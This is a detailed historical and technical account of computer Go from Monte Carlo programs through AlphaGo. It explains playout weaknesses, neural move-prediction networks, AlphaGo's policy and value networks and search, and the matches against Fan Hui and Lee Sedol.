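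A capturing race shows why more playouts do not help. Suppose a black group with three liberties and a white group with two are locked together, neither can make two eyes, and White moves first. White fills a liberty, Black fills one, White fills another, and Black captures. Black always wins this race if both sides play correctly. In playouts, though, both sides often play elsewhere, and White may win the race in, say, 40% of them. If the game depends on the race, the program gives Black a 60% chance in a position that Black has already won.

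The search tree can correct such an error when only four moves are involved. Real races may last twenty moves, with threats elsewhere on the board interrupting them. Each threat and its answer push the end of the race deeper into the tree, often beyond the part the program has searched. Several unsettled fights at once are worse, because the program has to work out each one again for every way the others might go. Spectators of the 2014 match noticed that Crazy Stone had more trouble when more of the board was unsettled.

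Playouts also handle certain eye shapes badly. If a surrounded group has three empty points in a row inside it, the defender makes two eyes by playing in the middle, and the attacker kills the group by playing there first. Go players call this killing move a nakade. A playout that chooses other moves too often will treat the group as alive when it is dead, or the reverse. Dickhut knew that the standard advice for beating Monte Carlo programs was to create a capturing race involving both a nakade and a ko. He decided not to aim for such positions but expected them to arise anyway because they were common in his games.

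He saw another weakness in how programs played when behind. An experienced player in a slightly worse position keeps the game complicated and waits for a mistake, whereas Crazy Stone played to regain the lead at once. Althöfer had described similar behaviour in 2010 in The Many Faces of Go, which often began to make desperate moves when its estimated win rate dropped to about 40% and resigned at 30%.

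Coulom had made progress by adding patterns to the playouts and thought more could be gained that way, but he did not believe any set of patterns could cover every fight. He wanted playouts that adapted to the position during the game, so that once the search had found the right answer in one corner, later playouts would use it. Programmers had proposed several ways to do this, but none worked well enough yet. Kato wanted to combine the playouts with a separate solver for life-and-death problems, which he said people had attempted for half a century without success. He also suggested better learning methods and "associative memories".

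### Weak choice of moves

Programs also wasted much of their search on the wrong moves. Crazy Stone made opening mistakes that Dickhut had half expected after practising against the commercial version. In one game it failed to strengthen its position on the side after a corner invasion, and in another it made a short jump where it should have extended along the edge. Dickhut still found it difficult to turn these mistakes into a good position.

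Long plans were a harder problem. In the 2012 thread started by yoyoma, the member hyperpape doubted that Monte Carlo tree search could play like a strong professional, citing a move by the Japanese master Sakata whose value became clear only after a sequence of about 21 moves. If a program's patterns had an 80% chance of including the right move among the few it searches seriously, the program would have less than a 1% chance of seriously searching all 21 moves of such a sequence. More computing power lets a program consider more moves at each turn, but the computation required multiplies with every move of the sequence.

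In the interviews, Coulom and Kato talked much more about playouts than about move selection. The two are connected because a program that selected moves better would need fewer playouts to reach the end of a fight and would rely less on random play to settle it. Tests with neural networks soon showed how much programs gained from better move selection.

### Small teams and slow tests

Coulom was Crazy Stone's only programmer, although its publisher, Unbalance, supported him and his university gave him free time and access to large computers. Zen's team had two members, and Kato also handled its publicity. Grace lists nine programs by individuals or pairs, including Crazy Stone and Zen, and five by university groups.

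Developers spent much of their time on testing, because each change to the playouts required thousands of games. Kato recalled that Gelly had called this work black magic, since no theory predicted which changes would help. An improvement of 10 Elo points raises the win rate against the old version from 50% to 51.4%, and it takes about 4,600 games to reduce the margin of error to 1.4 percentage points. At 40 minutes a game, a single computer would need more than four months to play them. Kato said that confirming an improvement to Zen usually took a few months or more.

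The same small teams made the rapid gains of 2009 to 2012 and then slowed down, so team size cannot explain the change. They had probably used up the improvements that were easy to find, leaving problems that needed either a new idea or far more testing than one or two people could do. Alex Champandard, a specialist in AI for games, recalled that experts at a gathering about a year before AlphaGo's victory became public generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

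### Forecasts before AlphaGo

Around 2010 and 2011, several programmers expected Monte Carlo tree search to reach its limit soon. Althöfer had believed them, but after Zen's wins over Takemiya in March 2012 he no longer knew what to expect. He wrote in *Provocative Question*, "The heavens for computer go seem to be open". But the programmers had been right about a limit, as Zen had just reached the rank where it would stay for almost four years.

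Yamashita extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in about four years. The best program was then 5 dan in fast games, and a 9-dan professional is amateur 9 dan on Wedd's scale, so a gain of one rank a year would also have closed the gap in 2015. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, only a few months later than forecast, but the trend had not continued. The best programs other than AlphaGo were still about three ranks short in autumn 2015.

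Players on the Life in 19×19 forum also expected the rise to continue. In the spring of 2012, 27 members voted on when a program would consistently hold 7 dan on KGS, and 22 chose two years or less. Nobody chose the option of three to five years, though Zen first reached that rank after three years and ten months. Members were more cautious about games against professionals. In reply to Althöfer, one guessed that a program would need about ten years to beat a professional in an even game, and another thought that a top player would probably never lose to a program that gave them a handicap.

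By 2014 the slowdown had affected forecasts. Coulom told *Wired* that year that programs might need another ten years to beat the best players without a handicap. This was reasonable given the recent record, since gaining three ranks at less than 0.3 a year would take more than a decade. When codecentric asked him in October how long professionals would stay ahead, he said he had no idea, but that unbeatable programs might come "very fast" once someone solved the playout problem.

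Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, was more optimistic. At a conference in early 2015, he said superhuman Go would take five years at most. The person who asked him published his answer from memory, and only after the news of AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast printed at the time. Still, it suggests that not all researchers outside computer Go shared Coulom's estimate.

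## Neural networks that predict moves, 2014 to January 2016

In December 2014, two groups published neural networks that could play decent Go without any search. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) describes a network trained at the University of Edinburgh. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang, Sutskever and Silver, 2014) describes a larger one trained by a group mostly at Google, all four of whom later worked on AlphaGo. Other programmers soon combined such networks with Monte Carlo tree search. In January 2016, the highest KGS rank held by a program rose for the first time in almost four years.

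### How a network reads the board

Both groups used convolutional networks, a design that had recently transformed image recognition. A colour photograph has three numbers for every pixel, for red, green and blue. Clark and Storkey gave their network eight numbers for every point of the board, arranged as eight 19×19 grids. Three grids mark the player's own stones with one, two, or three or more liberties, and three do the same for the opponent's stones. One marks a point where ko forbids a move, and the last marks the area beyond the edge.

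The first layer of the network slides small filters over these grids. A filter is a table of weights, for example 7×7 weights for each of the eight grids, or 392 in all. At each point the program multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. One filter might give high totals wherever an enemy stone has a single liberty. The same filter covers the whole board, so the network does not have to learn a shape separately for every location. Each filter produces a new 19×19 grid, and the next layer applies its own filters to those grids, combining small shapes into larger ones. The score of a move can depend on stones up to 13 lines away in Maddison and colleagues' 12-layer network, but only up to four or five lines away in a three-layer version.

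The last layer gives each point a score s, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

p = e^s / (sum of e^s over all moves)

Three moves with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. During training, the program compares these probabilities with the move an expert played. If the expert chose the second move, the program adjusts the weights to raise that move's score in proportion to the missing 76%, and to lower the other two scores in proportion to 67% and 9%. It repeats this over millions of positions.

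Coulom's pattern method for Crazy Stone used an equivalent formula, since multiplying the strengths of features is the same as adding their logarithms. But Coulom had to specify the kinds of features, while a deep network learns its own and can use much more of the board.

Neural networks that predict moves addressed the poor move selection that had held back the programs of 2012 to 2015. In Maddison and colleagues' tests, the expert's move was among the network's ten most probable moves 94% of the time. If that rate applied to every move in a 21-move sequence, a search limited to ten moves per position would include the whole sequence about 27% of the time, compared with less than 1% at a rate of 80%. The decisive moves in a fight are probably harder to predict than average, so 27% is optimistic.

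Networks were far too slow to replace the rules that chose moves in playouts. Maddison and colleagues' network took 0.15 seconds to process 128 positions, so a playout of 300 moves would have taken about a third of a second. Programmers instead used networks in the search tree, where better moves let the search follow a fight further before random play took over.

### The networks of December 2014

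Earlier programs that predicted expert moves had played badly. Clark and Storkey cite a network from 2003 that predicted 25% of professional moves and consistently lost to GNU Go. Their own network had eight layers and took four days to train on one graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many multiplications at once. They trained one copy on professional games and another on games between strong KGS players, with nearly 15 million positions each. The copies predicted 41.1% and 44.4% of the moves, respectively, in games not used in training.

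To test playing strength, Clark and Storkey had the network play its most probable move every time. The version trained on KGS games won 86% of 200 games against GNU Go, and other combinations of rules and training games gave between 85% and 91%. It won 12% of its games against Fuego, a Monte Carlo program given ten seconds a move. These results put the network 315 Elo points above GNU Go and 346 below Fuego. Clark and Storkey put GNU Go at 6 to 8 kyu and Fuego at 2 to 3 kyu under these conditions, so they estimated their network at 4 to 5 kyu without testing it against people.

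Maddison and colleagues trained a network on 27.4 million positions from KGS, using 50 GPUs. The network also received the rank of the player whose move it had to predict, so they could set it to imitate a 9 dan. It predicted 55.2% of moves. Huang, an amateur 6 dan, predicted 52% of a sample, but the margin of error was too wide to show whether he or the network was better. The network won 97.2% of its games against GNU Go. Against Pachi, it won 47.4% when Pachi ran 10,000 playouts a move and 11.0% when Pachi ran 100,000.

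Accuracy and strength rose together as Maddison and colleagues enlarged their network, but the relation breaks down between the two groups.

| Network | Moves predicted | Wins against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| Maddison and colleagues, 3 layers, 16 filters each | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| Maddison and colleagues, 3 layers, 128 filters each | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| Maddison and colleagues, 6 layers | 51.2% | 84.4% |
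| Maddison and colleagues, 12 layers | 55.2% | 97.2% |
| Clark and Storkey, small version, 5 layers | 36.8% | 71% |
| Clark and Storkey, 8 layers | 44.4% | 86% |

Clark and Storkey's small network predicted slightly fewer moves correctly than Maddison and colleagues' smallest network but won about twenty times as often. The most likely reason is that Clark and Storkey deliberately left recent moves out of the input. Players often reply close to the last move, so a network given its location can predict well while learning little about the position. The networks also differed in size and training games, and neither group tested this explanation directly.

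Few Go programmers had expected deep networks to work this well. On the computer-go mailing list in January 2016, Althöfer recalled advising a colleague about a year earlier not to make them a central topic of a research proposal, and called that advice the worst misjudgement of his mathematical career. The programmer Detlef Schmicker had once asked a friend with a doctorate in neural networks whether they could replace patterns, and the friend thought they would probably generalise badly. Schmicker now believed that the new networks worked well because they were large, which fits the results in the table.

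Maddison and colleagues also added their network to a tree search. The search ran about 47,000 playouts a second, but the network could process only about 850 positions in that time, so the search continued without waiting for the network's probabilities and used them when they arrived. With 100,000 playouts a move, the combination beat the network alone in 87% of games. The network sometimes played as if a large dead group were alive or a large living group were dead, and a search could correct some of these mistakes by playing out the fight.

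### Darkforest

Yuandong Tian of Facebook and Yan Zhu of Rutgers University began work on their program, Darkforest, in May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). Their 2016 paper, *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, describes a 12-layer network that trained for about two weeks on four GPUs in one machine.

Their main change was to train the network to predict the next three moves instead of one: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. They hoped this would teach it where play was heading. The change hardly affected accuracy on the immediate move, but it raised the win rate against Pachi with 10,000 playouts by 10 to 15 percentage points. This may be because one or two moves can decide a game, but prediction accuracy counts every move equally.

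Tian and Zhu put three versions on KGS. None used search, except for a small module that read ladders, which were too rare in the training games for the network to learn. Darkfores1 used the three-move training, professional games and a few extra inputs. Darkfores2 was the same network after more careful training.

| Network without search | Wins against Pachi, 10,000 playouts | Wins against Pachi, 100,000 playouts | KGS rank |
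|---|---|---|---|
| Maddison and colleagues | 47% | 11% | Not rated |
| Darkforest | 72% | 27% | 1 kyu to 1 dan |
| Darkfores1 | 89% | 59% | Strong 2 dan |
| Darkfores2 | 94% | 73% | 3 dan |

The KGS ranks are better evidence than Clark and Storkey's estimate because they come from around 100 games a day against people. They are also consistent with the results against Pachi, whose best KGS rank was 2 dan. Darkforest was about 170 Elo points weaker than Pachi, darkfores1 about 60 stronger and darkfores2 about 170 stronger. On the same scale, Maddison and colleagues' network would have been about 1 or 2 kyu. Networks without search had therefore improved by three or four ranks in about a year.

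Tian and Zhu then added a tree search that waited for the network to process each new position. The wait meant far fewer playouts, but with 1,000 of them Darkforest still beat its own network playing without search in 85% of games. It won 92% when the search considered only the network's top three moves in each position instead of up to twenty. Considering fewer moves lets the search look further ahead, provided the right move is among them.

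The combined program, darkfmcts3, held a stable 5 dan on KGS with 75,000 playouts a move, taking 13 seconds a move on 44 GPUs. A version with 5,000 playouts ran on a single machine with four GPUs and won all 250 of its games against Pachi with 10,000 playouts. Tian and Zhu report that the top three or five moves still sometimes left out the one move that would save a group, and that the program handled two simultaneous kos badly.

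On 10 January 2016 darkfmcts3 came third in a KGS tournament, behind Zen and DolBaram. It lost to Zen on time in a won position, and Tian and Zhu believe it would otherwise have finished first. But according to the results in *Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2016), that win would only have tied it with DolBaram, which had beaten it. Aya and HiraBot also used neural networks and finished well behind the leaders, so a network did not guarantee a strong program.

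### Zen19X

Darkforest reached the level at which other programs had stalled, but did not pass it. Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, was the first program to pass it publicly. It entered the 7-dan range on KGS on 28 January 2016, as yoyoma reported that day. The rank looked doubtful at first, because almost all its games were against low-dan players with handicaps. But within three days it had beaten two 6 dans, two 7 dans and two 8 dans, one of them Pavol Lisý, a 1-dan professional. Lisý played that game without komi, which gave Zen an advantage of about half a stone.

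Zen's results against stronger professionals also improved. In February it beat Atsushi Ida (8p) with four stones, and in March it beat Koichi Kobayashi (9p) with three, according to computer-go.info. Under Wedd's rules, the game against Kobayashi tested a level between 6 and 7 dan. Darkforest lost to Kobayashi at the same handicap.

Zen19X ran on one server, with 20 cores according to the match list and 24 according to earlier reports. The Zen that Kato had placed in the middle of 5 dan in October 2015 used 64 cores, so most of the gain must have come from the software. How much came from neural networks is less certain. Uberdude (2016), in *Darkforest and Zen 3 stones vs Kobayashi Koichi 9p*, described them as a recent addition to Zen. But the published hardware list includes no GPU, and according to a translated report of a press conference in Japan on 1 March, posted by pookpooi (2016)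 in *Deep Zen Go*, Zen's developer was seeking a sponsor because he lacked the resources to develop deep learning. Zen may have had only a small network, which ordinary processors can run.

Zen19X reached 7 dan one day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo, too soon for the announcement to have caused the improvement. Programs from small teams outside DeepMind were already getting stronger again. Zen still had two developers, and Tian called Darkforest a one-man project, although he had a co-author and help from Facebook engineers. Some of this renewed progress came from DeepMind's own published research, since Tian and Zhu built directly on Maddison and colleagues' paper.

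### The remaining gap

AlphaGo was still much stronger. Silver and colleagues report that its single-machine version won 494 of 495 even games against other programs. When it gave its opponent a four-stone handicap, it won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. That handicap amounted to three free moves, or about three ranks. An 86% win rate corresponds to a further 315 Elo points, or 1.4 ranks at KGS's 226 points per rank. Together, these put AlphaGo about 4.4 ranks above that version of Zen. The same calculation puts it about four ranks above Crazy Stone.

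yoyoma guessed that both opponents were about 5 dan on KGS. If so, Zen19X had closed about two ranks of the gap and was still about two and a half behind. AlphaGo's distributed version, which played Fan Hui, beat the single-machine version in 77% of games, which adds nearly another rank. Zen's team estimated the gap at 500 Elo points, or a little over two ranks, and hoped to close it within a year with a sponsor's servers. All these figures are rough, because they depend on a guess about the opponents' rank and on few even games by Zen19X.

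Darkforest's network predicted 57.1% of expert moves, against 57.0% for AlphaGo's policy network, but Darkforest, at 5 dan, was four or five ranks behind AlphaGo. Tian attributed the gap to AlphaGo's larger team, its faster computers, and its value network, which Darkforest lacked.

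## AlphaGo, October 2015 to March 2016

AlphaGo kept the tree search and playouts of earlier Monte Carlo programs and added two kinds of neural network. Its policy network proposed moves, as the networks of 2014 had done. Its value network estimated the winner from a single position, something Go programmers had tried to do for decades with little success. In October 2015 the version now known as AlphaGo Fan beat Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016 a stronger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

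### The policy network

DeepMind first trained a network to imitate strong amateurs. The training data were about 30 million positions from 160,000 KGS games by players of 6 to 9 dan. The network had 13 layers, and its input described each point of the board with 48 numbers. Most of these recorded simple facts, such as the colour of a stone, its liberties and how long ago it was played. Two came from a small search that read ladders, so the network did not have to learn ladders from examples. Training took about three weeks on 50 GPUs.

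The most accurate network predicted 57.0% of the moves in positions kept out of training, but AlphaGo used a faster one. The more accurate network had 256 filters per layer and averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which made it more than eleven times slower. Silver and colleagues tested several networks against the match version, first by playing the move each network rated most probable and then by using each network in AlphaGo's search.

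| Network | Moves predicted | Wins without search | Wins with search | Time per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 filters | 54.6% | 36% | 53% | 2.8 ms |
| 192 filters (match version) | 55.4% | 50% | 50% | 4.8 ms |
| 256 filters | 55.9% | 67% | 55% | 7.1 ms |
| 256 filters, eight orientations | 57.0% | 69% | 5% | 55.3 ms |

The more accurate networks won more often when they played without search. During search, however, a slow network processes fewer positions in the same time, and the most accurate network won only 5% of its games.

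Even the match version was far too slow for playouts, so DeepMind trained a much simpler model for those, which adds up the weights of small patterns around each move. It predicted only 24.2% of expert moves but chose a move in two millionths of a second. Its patterns include about 8,000 nakade shapes, a kind of position that earlier playouts often got wrong.

### Improvement by self-play

A network that imitates amateurs learns to play likely moves, which are not always winning ones. DeepMind therefore copied the policy network and had the copy play earlier versions of itself. After each batch of 128 games, the training program adjusted the weights to make moves from won games more probable and moves from lost games less probable. Lost games also contain many good moves, but over 10,000 batches, or 1.28 million games, bad moves appear more often in losses. The program chose each opponent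 at random from a pool of old versions, because a network that always plays its latest self may learn only to exploit that version's mistakes.

This stage took one day on 50 GPUs. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any search, it won 85% of games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 playouts a move. Maddison and colleagues' network had won 11% under the same conditions.

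AlphaGo's search nevertheless used the original network, because the search played better with it. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a variety of promising moves, whereas self-play had concentrated the probability on a single best move. A search needs several candidates to compare. The improved network mainly produced games for training the value network.

### The value network

The value network has nearly the same design as the policy network, but it outputs a single number between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win). Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between this number and the actual result.

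DeepMind first trained the value network on every position of the KGS games, and it overfitted, memorising the training games instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. The 30 million positions came from only 160,000 games, so each result was attached to more than 180 positions on average, and consecutive positions differed by one stone. The network could reduce its training error by matching a position to its game and outputting that game's result.

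To keep the value network from memorising its training games, DeepMind generated 30 million new games and took one position from each. For each game, the program picked a random move number between 1 and 450, and the original policy network played all the moves before it. The program then played a random legal move for variety, and the improved policy network finished the game for both sides. The training set included only the position just after the random move and the game's final result. After a week of training on 50 GPUs, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network had memorised very little.

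Silver and colleagues then compared the value network with playouts on positions from human games. The network predicted the winner more accurately than the average of 100 fast playouts at every stage of the game. It was nearly as accurate as 100 playouts in which the improved policy network chose every move, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

### How the search used the networks

AlphaGo's search repeats the descent, playout, update and growth phases of earlier Monte Carlo programs, but it chooses moves and judges positions differently. During the descent it picks the move with the highest score:

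score = Q + u, with u proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus u is 5 × P × √(total tries) / (1 + N), where total tries includes every move in the position. The bonus leads the search to try likely moves first and shrinks as they are tried more often, so the choice depends increasingly on Q.

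The three moves from the earlier UCT example show the difference. Their win rates of 60%, 50% and 40% are 0.20, 0 and −0.20 on AlphaGo's scale. The probabilities here are invented.

| Tries | Q | P | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 | −0.20 | 0.02 | 0.09 | −0.11 |

UCT would try the third move next because it has had the fewest tries. AlphaGo tries the first because the policy network gives the third a low P, and the results of ten tries have not been good enough to offset that. If the third move's P were 0.30, its bonus would be 1.36 and AlphaGo would try it next.

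At the end of the descent, AlphaGo evaluates the new position with both the value network and one playout, and gives the two results equal weight. If the value network's output is 0.30 and the playout ends in a loss, which counts as −1, the combined value is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.35. Adding this to the first move's 60 earlier results lowers that move's average from 0.20 to 0.19. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often, and it resigns if its estimated chance of winning falls below 10%.

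The networks run on GPUs while CPUs continue the search. The search uses quick pattern-based estimates until the policy network's probabilities arrive. It adds a position to the tree only after about 40 visits, to save GPU time.

AlphaGo also did without an opening book, progressive widening and RAVE, all standard methods. It did not use RAVE, which Silver had helped to invent, because the method seemed to add nothing once a policy network supplied the probabilities. AlphaGo stored the most probable moves from the search tree with the stones around them, and when a playout reached a similar local pattern, it usually played the stored move. Coulom had wanted a similar feature for Crazy Stone.

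### The internal tournament

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo against five other programs, with five seconds a move, Chinese rules and a komi of 7½. Each program ran in its latest version on its own machine, with the best hardware configuration it supported. The single-machine AlphaGo used 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. A distributed version kept the search tree on one machine and sent playouts and network evaluations to others, using 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs in all.

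Single-machine AlphaGo lost only one of 495 even games, and the win rates for each opponent indicate that the loss was to Zen. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. White kept the komi in these games because the value network had been trained only on games with a komi of 7½.

| Player | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
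|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Fan Hui | – | – | 2,908 |
| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Crazy Stone with four stones | 32 | – | 2,526 |
| Zen with four stones | 8 | – | 2,413 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | – | 1,929 |
| Zen | 8 | – | 1,888 |
| Pachi with four stones | 16 | – | 1,756 |
| Pachi | 16 | – | 1,298 |
| Fuego | 16 | – | 1,148 |
| GNU Go | 1 | – | 431 |

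Running on one machine, AlphaGo was rated 961 points above Crazy Stone and 1,002 above Zen. A 961-point lead implies a 99.6% win rate, and the exact size of a gap is hard to measure when one program wins nearly every game. The handicap games are more informative because the weaker programs won some of them, but the ratings fit those results only loosely. AlphaGo's 364-point lead over Crazy Stone with four handicap stones implies an 89% win rate, while AlphaGo actually won 77% of those games. Crazy Stone's four-stone rating is a compromise because it also reflects games against weaker variants of AlphaGo.

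The hardware AlphaGo ran on changed its rating considerably, from 2,181 with a single GPU to 3,168 with 280.

### What each component contributed

In a second set of games, Silver and colleagues rated versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. All the versions ran on the same machine with five seconds per move. Those without the policy network used simple pattern-based probabilities instead.

| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo rating | Below full AlphaGo |
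|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 | – |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 | 474 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 | 713 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 | 813 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 | 1,235 |
| Yes, without search | No | No | 1,517 | 1,373 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 | 1,433 |

Darren Cook pointed out on the computer-go mailing list that any two of AlphaGo's three components made a program stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Removing the policy network weakened the program the most, and removing the value network weakened it the least. This is surprising because the value network was AlphaGo's main novelty, while other groups had already published policy networks.

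A version of AlphaGo that searched with only the policy network and playouts, the combination Maddison and colleagues had tried in 2014, was rated 2,416. That is 487 points above Crazy Stone, or about half of the full program's lead. Adding the value network gained the other 474 points. This division is approximate, because what a component adds depends on which others are present. The value network added 620 points to a version that had only playouts. AlphaGo's playouts used less Go knowledge than those of the best older programs, and the version that relied on them alone was 472 points weaker than Crazy Stone.

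The value network and playouts worked much better together than separately. Among versions that used the policy network, the one with both won 95% of its games against the one with only playouts and 99% against the one with only the value network. Silver and colleagues explain that the value network approximates the outcome of a game between strong players, while a playout gives the exact score of a game between weak players, so the two have different errors.

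Some match-ups involved very few games. According to the table of win rates, the policy network without search won every game against Zen, which is rated 371 points higher, but only 8% of its games against Crazy Stone. The Zen result is hard to believe and may be a printing error or the product of a few odd games.

### The match with Fan Hui

Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, had won the European championship in 2013, 2014 and 2015. In 2009 he had beaten a strong program, MoGo, by two games to one on the 9×9 board, according to computer-go.info. From 5 to 9 October 2015 he played one formal and one informal game a day against the distributed AlphaGo on the full board. He chose the time limits: an hour each and then three 30-second periods for the formal games, and only the 30-second periods for the informal ones. Both sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count.

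AlphaGo won the first formal game by 2½ points and the other four by resignation. It won the informal games 3–2, losing on the first and last days.

These two losses surprised Cook, because Fan Hui played each informal game after that day's formal game and should have been tired. Cook wondered whether the short time limits explained the losses or whether Fan Hui had changed his style, perhaps to play more aggressively. Hideki Kato of the Zen team suspected that AlphaGo spent about 30 seconds a move in both kinds of game. If so, the longer limit in the formal games should mainly have helped Fan Hui. Kato also asked why Google had not published the informal games, since people can learn more about a program from its losses. The pattern may be due to chance. If two losses fall at random among ten games, both land in the informal half 22% of the time.

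AlphaGo's rating depends on all ten games against Fan Hui, because they are the only link between him and the programs in DeepMind's tournament. AlphaGo won eight of them, and its 232-point lead over Fan Hui corresponds to a 79% win rate. With only ten games, a 95% interval for the lead runs from about zero to nearly 500 points. An error in the lead would shift all the programs' ratings together. The rating gaps between programs are based on many more games and do not depend on Fan Hui.

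### What changed before the Lee Sedol match

AlphaGo improved a great deal in the next five months. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) rated AlphaGo Fan at 3,144 points, almost the same as in 2016, and AlphaGo Lee at 3,739. These ratings came from a later tournament played at five seconds a move. The 595-point difference means AlphaGo Lee should win about 97% of games between them.

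The most important change in method was in the games used to train the value network. AlphaGo Fan's value network had learned from games that the policy network played without search, so it estimated who would win if two such players finished the game. AlphaGo Lee's learned from fast games that the whole program, including its search, played against itself, so the results in the training data came from much stronger play. DeepMind repeated the process several times, using each improved AlphaGo to produce the games for the next value network.

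DeepMind also enlarged both networks from 192 to 256 filters per layer and trained them for longer. Tests for the 2016 paper had already shown a small advantage for a 256-filter policy network, even though it was slower. AlphaGo Lee also evaluated positions faster because it ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks, instead of GPUs.

AlphaGo's developers also made it stronger by tuning search settings such as the size of the exploration bonus and the weight of the playouts. They first tried one setting at a time, playing 1,000 games for each value. With 400 GPUs, each value took 6.7 hours, so testing five values for each of six settings would have taken more than eight days. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a more efficient method. A statistical model predicts the win rate for untried settings.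 The program plays 50 games with the most promising combination, updates the model with the result and repeats. The best settings were very different from those the developers had chosen by hand. Many settings also depended on one another, so changing them one or two at a time could have missed the best combination.

Two rounds of tuning before the Lee Sedol match raised the win rate against the untuned program to 63.2% and 64.4%, gains of 94 and 103 Elo points. If these gains added up fully, they would account for a third of the 595 points, but gains against a near-copy tend to overstate real progress. DeepMind did not publish separate figures for the larger networks, the new training games or the TPUs.

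Chen and colleagues also tuned how AlphaGo divided its two hours among its moves. The best formula used the most time around move 150, shortly before the stage when AlphaGo's games against itself were usually decided. It won 66.5% of games against a version that spent 30 seconds on every move, a gain of about 119 points. The rating of 3,739 does not include this gain, because the tournament allowed five seconds for every move.

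In a later version of the search, the weight given to playouts in judging positions could change during the game. The best formula found by tuning relied more on the value network in the opening and more on playouts near the end, when playouts are shorter and leave less room for error. As development continued, DeepMind gave the value network more weight overall and eventually dropped playouts.

### The Lee Sedol match

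Google DeepMind (2016) announced the details of the match on 22 February, calling Lee the best player of the past decade. The games took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March, with no handicap and a komi of 7½. Each player had two hours, followed by three periods of 60 seconds. The prize was a million dollars, which DeepMind gave to charities and Go organisations after AlphaGo won. Lee received 170,000 dollars, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026).

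Some Go programmers had expected Lee to win. Petr Baudiš, who wrote Pachi, said on the computer-go mailing list that he would bet on Lee if someone explained the weaknesses of Go programs to Lee. He had seen no complicated fights in the Fan Hui games, and no new mechanism in AlphaGo for reading such fights. He expected AlphaGo to collapse in a long capturing race or among unusual life-and-death shapes, as other programs did. Aja Huang of DeepMind replied that AlphaGo had handled a capturing race in the fourth game against Fan Hui, and that it could give Crazy Stone and Zen a four-stone handicap. Baudiš answered that those programs were also bad at such fights, so beating them would not reveal the weakness. Huang could not say how strong AlphaGo had become since October.

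AlphaGo won the first three games, and *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) describes how Lee changed his approach from game to game. Lee attacked in the first, which was close throughout. He played safely in the second, and commentators thought he lost through mistakes in the endgame. That game included the best-known move of the match, AlphaGo's move 37. Commentators at first took it for a mistake, but it proved decisive, according to Google DeepMind (2026). In the third game Lee started a large ko fight on which the game depended, and AlphaGo won again. Programmers had considered ko fights a weakness of Monte Carlo programs, so this game counts against Baudiš's forecast.

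Lee won the fourth game, and AlphaGo won the fifth. The score alone is weak evidence that AlphaGo was the stronger player, because an equal player would have won at least four of the five games 19% of the time. The later tournament is better evidence, though still inflated. It rated AlphaGo Lee about 600 points above a version that had already won eight of ten games against a professional. AlphaGo's long winning runs against top professionals in 2017 left much less doubt.

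### The game AlphaGo lost

In the fourth game, on 13 March, AlphaGo had a strong position until Lee, playing White, placed move 78 between black stones in the centre of the board, a type of move called a wedge. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) reports that Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional who was commentating, credited the wedge with winning the game. AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79 and resigned after move 180.

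WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as saying that the value network's output was still around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply only at move 87. Uberdude reports in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* that Hassabis also said in an interview that AlphaGo had given Lee's wedge a probability of less than 1 in 10,000, and guesses that this number came from the policy network.

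If the policy network gave Lee's wedge a probability of about 1 in 10,000, the search rule explains why AlphaGo was unprepared. With the settings of the Fan Hui match, an untried move with a probability of 10% gets a bonus of 0.5 after a single playout. A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets the same bonus only after a million playouts. The search would therefore have spent almost no time on the wedge before Lee played it. AlphaGo normally keeps the part of its search tree that follows the move the opponent plays, but here that part would have contained very little.

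The low probability cannot fully explain the failure, because AlphaGo could search the new position once the wedge was on the board. It still chose a bad reply, and the value network's evaluations remained wrong for another eight moves. Both networks seem to have failed in the same position. This is a risk of the design, since the value network was trained on games in which AlphaGo's own policy network guided the choice of moves. If the policy network gives a certain kind of move a very low probability, the training games will contain few examples of what happens after it.

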